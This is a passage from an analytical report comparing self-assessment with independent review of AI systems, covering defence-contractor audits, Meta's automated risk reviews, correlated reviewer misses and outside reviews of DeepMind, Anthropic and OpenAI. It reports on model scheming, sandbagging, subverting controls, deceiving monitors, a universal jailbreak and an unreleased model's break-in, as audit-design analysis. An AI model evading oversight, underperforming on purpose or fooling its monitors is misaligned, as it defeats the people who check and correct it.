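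The suspension is evidence that outside assessment is expensive, but not that self-assessment is accurate. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 contractors that responded to a request for comments supported the pause, but they had a financial interest in it because they would have paid for the assessments. The Cyber AB told the department that self-assessment had already been tried and had failed. It accredits the assessors, so it has an interest in keeping outside assessment, but the 2019 audit supports its claim. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

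The defence evidence is more relevant to what AI vendors tell customers than to what a project team tells colleagues. A contractor could win work with a false score, just as a vendor can win a sale by overstating its product's security. A project team usually gains only an earlier launch by doing the same, and its company can inspect the system at any time. But the contractors had a fixed list of requirements. Questions about AI agents are often vaguer and the standards newer, so even honest answers are likely to be less accurate.

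### GovAssure and the systems nobody had assessed

The UK government has moved towards independent checks of its departments' systems through a scheme called GovAssure. Independent assessors had examined 58 critical IT systems by August 2024 and found significant gaps in their resilience to cyber attack, according to *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, from the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending. The office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) adds that several fundamental controls had low maturity, including asset management, monitoring and incident planning.

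These findings are about the systems and don't show that departments had misreported them. A department may know that its monitoring is poor but lack the staff to improve it. In 2023–24, one in three of the government's cyber security posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. Independent checks did not solve this problem. Government Transformation's *Government Cyber Resilience report* notes that departments still struggled to close the most pressing gaps once they had GovAssure's data.

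A shortage of skilled staff also limits self-assessment. If nobody on the invoice agent's team understands prompt injection, even an honest team can't assess it reliably.

The National Audit Office also reports that departments were using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were. Companies can expect a similar problem with AI. An employee can connect an AI agent to a mailbox without telling anyone, and a self-assessment scheme covers only the systems people register. The security team therefore has to search for unregistered agents, for example by checking the access tokens that the company's mail system has issued.

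### Meta's automated reviews

Meta used to have human reviewers evaluate the risks of nearly every new feature on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met them. Human review would no longer be the default, but teams could request it and projects with new risks could still get it.

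Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. NPR also reported that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments at the company had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

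Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later disputed NPR's account more directly. He said in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". By this account, people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. Sherman confirmed that product teams would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision.

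If Sherman's account is right, automation has the advantage of applying a rule the same way every time, even when a product manager with a deadline wants an exception. But the decision still depends on what the product team wrote in the questionnaire. If a team has forgotten that its feature sends data to another company, a good rule about such transfers will never be applied, whether a language model or a list of rules makes the decision.

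If Meta's auditors check only whether each decision followed from the questionnaire answers, they will miss those that are wrong. To find them, they would have to examine the products. Neither NPR nor IAPP reports how often the audits have found mistakes.

### The UK government's risk toolkit

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, is meant to help public-sector project teams identify and manage their own risks. A team works through a long list of questions, then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The risk score is the product of the two.

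This multiplication can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of losing £2 million. On the toolkit's scales that is "rare" (1) and "catastrophic" (5), so it scores 5. A 30% chance of losing £30,000 is "possible" (3) and "minor" (2), so it scores 6. The second risk scores higher even though its expected loss is £9,000, compared with £80,000 for the first.

The likelihood scale also leaves out the period it covers. An event with a 4% chance of happening each month has a 39% chance (1 − 0.96^12) of happening within a year. One honest team could therefore rate it "rare" and another "possible", and the second rating would triple the score.

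Some self-assessment answers are easier to check than others. For example, an outsider can confirm in minutes whether the team verifies data sets with a cryptographic hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) before using them. But when asked whether the AI system causes "any security issues when deployed and scaled", a team that doesn't know of any will answer no, whether or not it has looked.

The toolkit addresses some of these weaknesses. It recommends that each team have an identifiable leader, called an AI governance officer, and that the department's board approve how much risk it will accept. Its suggestions include red teaming by outside experts, and testing by separate teams to counter groupthink and the temptation to continue because of money already spent. But these are only options, and the toolkit describes itself as a starting point. It would be useful for a team planning the invoice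 agent, but a completed workbook would be a poor basis for approving the agent.

### Better questions and better evidence

The advice for choosing a review tier, to ask for facts instead of ratings, applies to the whole self-assessment. The vendor survey by Kiteworks (2026) based its scores on specific facts, such as whether a contractor had documented its self-assessment, because confidence was not a reliable sign of readiness. Those facts were also self-reported, but somebody could have checked them. For the invoice agent, the company could replace its vague questions as follows.

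| Instead of asking | Ask | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Is access appropriately restricted? | Which records can the agent's account change? | A permission export from the finance database |
| Is the risk of prompt injection low? | How many attacks did the team try, and which ones succeeded? | The raw test results |
| Is there adequate human oversight? | What happens to a payment request without a clerk's login? | The payment system's record of a refused request |
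| Can staff stop the agent? | When did someone outside the team last stop it, and how long did it take? | A dated record of the drill |

Evidence should come directly from the systems where possible. An export that the finance database sends to the security team is better than a screenshot from the builder, who might have taken it before adding a permission. Requiring evidence also makes the form slower to complete, but much of the extra time goes into work that the builder could otherwise skip.

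Factual questions cover only what their author thought of, so the form should end with an open question, such as "What is the most damaging thing this system could do that we haven't asked about?" A person has to read the answers, because software can't easily check them.

A named person should then sign the form. Under CMMC, a contractor must affirm its compliance after each self-assessment and every year afterwards, or a Level 2 assessment lapses. A manager who has to confirm that the agent can't edit bank details may ask to see the permission export, but one who only has to sign a statement that the agent is "secure" probably won't.

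A second internal team can find flaws the builders can't see. Its members don't have to be security specialists. For example, someone who built a different agent might spend half a day going through the form and trying to prove one answer wrong. Two teams that regularly review each other may start approving each other's work as a favour, so the security team should choose the pairs and change them from time to time.

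### How many declarations to check

Random checks make it riskier to give a false answer. Suppose that a false declaration would gain a team or company G, that the chance of a check is q, and that the penalty if the check exposes the lie is F. Lying does not pay on average when

q × F > G

With a gain of $50,000 and a penalty of $500,000, the company needs to check more than 10% of declarations.

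This assumes that a check always exposes a false declaration. If it does so only 80% of the time, the company has to check more than 12.5% of declarations. The checks must also be unpredictable, because the average rate of checks won't deter a team that knows it won't be checked this year.

By October 2024, government assessors had checked 357 organisations, including the department's major contractors. Even if all 357 were among the 8,350 that would need outside assessments, that is only about 4%. At that rate, the penalty would have to be more than 23 times the gain. The department also chose whom to check by priority rather than at random, so a small contractor's chance of being checked was probably even lower.

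Colleagues can make a false answer more likely to be detected, without any extra checks. MORSECORP's head of security brought the case against the company under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The Department of Justice put that share at $851,000, about 18% of the settlement. A company can't offer its staff rewards like that, but it can give them a confidential way to report a false answer.

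A company also can't fine its own builders $500,000. A more realistic penalty is to take away a team's right to assess itself. For the invoice agent, avoiding a two-month wait for review is worth $20,000. If a false answer meant that the team's next five systems each had to wait two months, at the same cost per system, the penalty would be $100,000, and the company would need to check more than 20% of declarations to make lying unprofitable. Even then, the penalty may not deter a builder, who might get a bonus for launching on time and move to another department before anyone checks.

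Deterrence can also fail when the stakes are high. If a false declaration would bring in $1 million and the largest possible penalty is $500,000, the company would have to check more than 200% of declarations under the formula, which is impossible. It would have to verify the claim before launch instead of relying on a penalty afterwards. Even a penalty large enough to deter most people won't recover money that the agent has already sent to a criminal.

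### Honest mistakes

The biggest weakness of deterrence is that it has no effect on people who believe their answers are correct. Suppose a company has 40 self-assessed systems, and two of the forms are knowingly false while six contain honest mistakes. A severe enough penalty might prevent both false declarations, but it won't correct any of the mistakes. If the company checks 10% of the forms each year, it will find an average of 0.6 of the six mistakes per year.

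Even if all four checked systems match their forms, as many as 20 of the 40 forms could still contain errors, by the 95% standard used earlier for clean tests. Checking at this rate can discourage lying, but estimating how accurate the answers are would take many more checks.

Harsh penalties can make honest errors worse, because a builder who discovers a mistake after signing has a reason to keep quiet. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the MORSECORP settlement as the first of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its self-assessment promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower score. The case suggests that a company could do better by forgiving any mistake a team corrects within, say, a week of finding it, and penalizing only teams that knew of a mistake and did nothing.

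The company has to check more systems to find honest mistakes, and software can do much of this with little effort. The weekly permission check in the invoice agent's approval would work for every self-assessed system and would reveal excess access whether the builder had lied about it, forgotten it or never known of it. Reviewers could then spend their time on what software can't check, such as whether outsiders can write in a particular notes field.

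### Where self-assessment is enough

A company can reasonably rely on self-assessment when all of the following are true:

- The worst possible outcome is small or easy to undo, and someone outside the team has confirmed the limit that keeps it so.
- The system is of a familiar kind, so the form covers the ways in which it is likely to fail.
- Somebody on the team has the knowledge to answer the questions.
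- The answers are facts with evidence attached, and a named person has signed them.
- The security team checks enough forms, unpredictably, for a false answer not to pay.
- The team did not choose its own risk level. (New South Wales replaced agencies' self-ratings with a calculated rating for a similar reason.)
- An error in this system would not be repeated across many others through a shared component.

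A tool that summarises public news for staff and cannot access company data or send anything would probably meet all these conditions. An outside review would cost more than it could save.

In its original form, the invoice agent fails the first condition because it could misdirect $50,000 a day and a bank transfer is hard to reverse. It still fails if a clerk starts every payment, because it could reveal one supplier's prices to another, which the company can't undo. The builder should still complete the self-assessment, since it gives the reviewers specific claims to test. If the permission export contradicts the first answer, they will know to be more sceptical about the rest.

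## What does independent review add, and how independent must it be?

An independent reviewer has less reason than the builder to overlook a problem, and may notice things the builder can't see. A reviewer can have one of these advantages without the other. A colleague from another team sees the system from a new perspective but answers to the same managers, and an outside firm may depend on the builder for its next contract.

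Independence is therefore a matter of degree. For a system like the invoice agent, the builder's colleagues may be independent enough if they use different methods. When a failure would hurt people who can't see the evidence, it matters much more who chooses the reviewer, who pays them, and who can stop them from publishing.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The best evidence on reviewers' incentives comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. Some plants kept the old system. For the others, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool,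 and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited later reduced their pollution.

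All of these auditors were outsiders, so hiring an outsider is not enough. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the choice of auditor, the pay or the repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than security, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, while no instrument can measure whether safeguards are adequate. The nearest equivalent would be to have a second tester repeat a sample of the first tester's attacks.

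The company with the invoice agent can copy part of the Gujarat reform at almost no cost by having its internal auditor, rather than the builder, choose and pay the security firm. If the builder picks the firm and pays it from the project's budget, the firm knows that a harsh report could lose it the next job.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with the right incentives still needs enough time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

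| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks, with several versions of one system and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice |
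| 2. Moderate | Months, with some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
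| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

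The higher levels exist mainly to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an audit is accurate about what it examined but misleading about the company. For example, a level 1 audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 might have been entirely accurate, yet it would have revealed almost nothing about the unreleased model that was about to break into Hugging Face. Treating an audit of the invoice agent's rented model as an audit of the agent would be the same error on a small scale.

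At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so the audit shares some of the weakness of self-assessment. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

The rules on conflicts of interest also become stricter at each level. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts, and level 2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Level 3 is the first to require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors. The Gujarat trial suggests that this requirement should start at a lower level. Paying auditors from a common fund doesn't require years of access, so developers could do it for a three-week test.

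### Grading the reviewer, the tools and the evidence

The assurance levels mainly describe how much an auditor sees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead grades how independent an audit of an AI agent is, from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

| Grade | Who controls the reviewer? | What do the reviewer's AI tools share with the system? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
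|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same management, through a second team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, though the model version differs | The operator or supplier, because they control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | Only a supplier that fabricated a record before anyone signed it |
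| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No AI component (the reviewer may use ordinary code, for example) | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced it |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only the weakest point. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account of its work, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If the company won't disclose what its system runs on, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

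Companies seem most likely to forget the third question. The security reviewer might read the invoice agent's logs carefully without asking who can edit them. The bank's record of payments is better evidence, because neither the agent nor the builder can change it.

A digital signature can prove that nobody altered a record, but not that the record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that found 74 of its recordings of web addresses had stopped at exactly the size limit of its recording tool. The invoice agent's log could have the same problem if it keeps only the first few pages of each attachment. Each important record should therefore state what it covers and what it leaves out.

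### When reviewers miss the same faults

The earlier example of a builder and a second reviewer covered only fully independent misses and identical ones. Most pairs of reviewers are somewhere in between. If each of two reviewers misses a share p of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the correlation ρ is 0 and both miss 0.2², or 4%, of the faults. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, three times as many. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the faults that got past the first, instead of 80%.

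Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. A group of n reviewers, each pair with correlation ρ, is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 9/5, or 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/ρ, or two.

| Correlation | Faults that two reviewers both miss | Independent reviewers that nine are worth |
|---|---|---|
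| 0 | 4% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 1.1 |

The formula behind the last column comes from survey sampling and measures how much averaging the reviewers' verdicts reduces random error, not the chance that all nine miss a particular fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with reviewers who each miss 10% of faults and have a correlation of about 0.44, so that any two both miss 4.9%. All nine still miss 4.6% if the overlap exists because some faults are invisible to everyone, but only 0.9% if it exists because faults vary smoothly in difficulty.

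Data on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these cases, so a company that finds that its two reviewers often miss the same things doesn't know whether a third would help. It can find out by having three people check the same system, ideally one in which someone has planted known faults.

People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if failures were independent, probably because the same inputs were hard for everyone. So 4% is the best case for two reviewers, even if they have never met.

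The easiest way to keep reviewers from making the same mistakes is probably to have them use different methods. If three people read the invoice agent's self-assessment, they may all accept the same wrong assumption. They are less likely to do so if one exports the agent's permissions, another attacks the agent by email, and the third goes through the payment records.

### AI models as reviewers

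A company might use one AI model to check another because a model can read every transaction, while a person has time for only a sample. The check adds less if both systems tend to miss the same problems. This is a particular concern when they are built on the same model, because they share much more than two people who took the same course.

Using models from several suppliers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. The judges rated text rather than auditing agents, so the figure may not carry over to security reviews.

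Suppose the invoice company adds a second model that reads each supplier's email and decides whether the agent's payment request is legitimate. If a forged email fools each model 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through 12% of forgeries. The real share could be higher, because an attacker who knows about the second model can write an email meant to fool both. A few lines of ordinary code comparing the invoice with the purchase order would be a better check, because the email's wording can't affect the comparison. But the code catches only the problems its author anticipated, so it can't replace a reviewer who looks for others.

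Ghanem and Al-Bander work through a very similar case, an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and flags discrepancies. An internal audit team reviews it with a second agent from the same model family and reads the supplier's logs. They calculate that, among the types of fault that leave any trace in the logs, this review catches and reports 5.9% of those the first agent missed.

This 5.9% comes from a model with assumed parameters, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of each agent's misses have a cause that affects both agents. Under that assumption, the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which gives 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). When they vary the two assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors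 would find by themselves.

The comparisons between kinds of review are more useful than any single percentage. For each kind of review, the table shows the model's results for the type of fault that review detects least often, because an attacker could choose that type.

| Review | Grades (control, tools, evidence) | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, supplier's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
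| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and ordinary code, evidence from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, otherwise the same as the previous row | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models and ordinary code, supplier's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |

Under these assumptions, an internal team with different tools does far better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. The internal team's result falls to 30.6% if mixing suppliers reduces shared misses less than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, but that is still more than three times the outside firm's. A company choosing between an outside firm and different tools should therefore consider the tools first, at least if it trusts its internal team to report what it finds.

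The table also shows a weakness in counting only the lowest grade. The internal team with different tools gets an overall grade of 1. A review with a 2 on all three questions ranks above it but detects less in its worst case, at 45.8%. (That order reverses under the less favourable assumption about mixing suppliers.) Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem and want auditors to publish all three grades. They keep the lowest grade as a summary because it overstated the worst-case result in 27% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 92% for an average.

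They also want a named person to sign the audit's conclusion, even when AI systems have gathered much of the evidence. That seems right, because a model faces no consequences if its conclusion is wrong.

### What outsiders found in DeepMind's safety case

Real reviews give some idea of what outsiders find. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer does not intend. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini's test results suggested it fell short.

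*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

Some of the most important gaps were basic. The safety case did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the "AI model" included tools and memory. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would need to know which meaning was intended.

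The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two faulty software releases caused such harm without any stealth. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

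CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample, and Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a model trying to cause such an outcome might only need to get one bad change approved.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. DeepMind also had no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

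The review has its own limits. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a decision or had written it as research. DeepMind may also have done some of the missing analysis without publishing it. The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date of Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, too late to affect the original release.

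Their reviewers each read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns before the group discussed it, a practice that is easy to copy. They also advise reviewers to make their own list of how harm could occur before comparing it with the developer's. A tester of the invoice agent could spend the first morning listing ways to steal money before opening the builder's self-assessment. This should make the tester less likely to miss what the builder missed.

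### What METR found at Anthropic

Reviewers with access to private documents can also check whether a company's public statements match its internal views. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

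The published sentence was an understatement but not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. The understatement still mattered because the company was so close to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the models were further from the threshold.

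METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In length and access, this comes close to a level 2 audit.

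The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

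This is a reasonable compromise, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR took no payment, which helps, but Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If those models helped to analyse Anthropic's data, that part of the work would get a low grade for shared tools, although people made the final judgements.

The terms were better than some METR had accepted earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with that power can block a reviewer's conclusions, which it could not do if it could only redact confidential facts.

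### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer for weeks or months. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations.

Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models.

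Transluce's assessors have much narrower access than an OpenAI employee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that gives Transluce access to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce may request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree to sensible requests.

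Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry might not raise it under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessing organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

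The terms on conflicts of interest are mixed. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality, and its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

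OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

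Transluce controls the wording of its own report, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is probably the most serious restriction, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings, so the board could act on a problem with an internal model, but outsiders might never hear of it.

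GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before the pilot was announced, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It says developers should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assessors cover alignment well and monitoring to some extent, but none is mainly examining security controls and permissions, which a security reviewer would most want to see covered and which were central to the July incident.

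### What outside review costs

The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work, and METR's work at Anthropic took more than six. Developers often release models faster than that. If reviewers start late, they may examine a version that nobody will use.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets around the model's safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Anyone who heard only that a government institute had tested the safeguards would have been more confident than the evidence justified. A company that hires testers for its invoice agent should keep at least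 a day of their time for the version that will go live.

Deeper access also gives more people the chance to leak or steal something valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors. The invoice company can more easily give testers a copy of the finance database with invented suppliers and prices.

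Expertise is also scarce. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, worked at Anthropic, and is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's reports suggest that it is good at this work, but if it tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, it may do so at every major developer. The formula for correlated misses also applies across companies, which is a good reason to fund evaluators with different methods.

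Capture, in which reviewers come to serve the organisation they are supposed to check, can work differently in AI than it did in Gujarat's pollution audits. The plants there had power over their auditors because they paid them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept access and tokens from developers. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to invite it back, so paying evaluators from a central fund would solve less of the problem than it did for pollution audits. A guaranteed right of access would probably matter more.

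Developers also influence the rules for independent review. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's public claims were too optimistic.

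### Licensed verification organisations

Some of these problems would be smaller if someone other than the developer decided who was qualified to do the review. Several proposals would have governments license private verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different certificates for different specialities. A non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

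Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a version in which developers volunteer for verification and gain some legal protection if they pass. The protection gives developers a reason to take part even though the law does not require it. Private organisations can probably also hire specialists and update their tests faster than a government agency can.

But a licence shows that a reviewer is qualified, not independent. If developers can choose among licensed organisations, the most lenient one may get the most business, as in Gujarat. Legal protection makes this worse, because it makes a pass more valuable to the developer. Assigning reviewers at random would help, though this is difficult when only a few organisations understand the technology.

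Licensing could also create a shortage of reviewers, like the one in the Pentagon's programme for defence contractors. Strict requirements would keep out incompetent reviewers but lengthen the wait for reviews, and loosening them to shorten the wait would make the certificates weak evidence of security.

The hardest problem is that nobody yet knows how often AI auditors miss serious faults, so a licensing body would have little basis for deciding which auditors are good enough. To start measuring this, it could, for example, build a test company with an agent like the invoice agent, plant 20 known faults in the agent's permissions, logs and payment tool, and have each applicant review it. The results would show how many faults each applicant misses and which faults they all miss.

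## Where do rules require an outside reviewer?

Few rules require an outside review of an AI system before deployment. Most accept a self-assessment, and the exceptions usually depend on what the system is for or who is buying it. Under the main AI rules of the EU, California, Canada and the US federal government, a private company could launch the invoice agent without an outside review.

### Counting the rules in twenty jurisdictions

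*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, in places where no company trains frontier models, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread across 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow review by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two, so fewer than 30 require an outside reviewer.

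The researchers read laws, unpassed bills, official guidance and national strategies, all dated 30 July 2026 or earlier. They counted a provision only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what. For example, they did not count a duty to hold a yearly audit if the provision didn't specify what the auditor should examine. They normally made one record for each section of a document.

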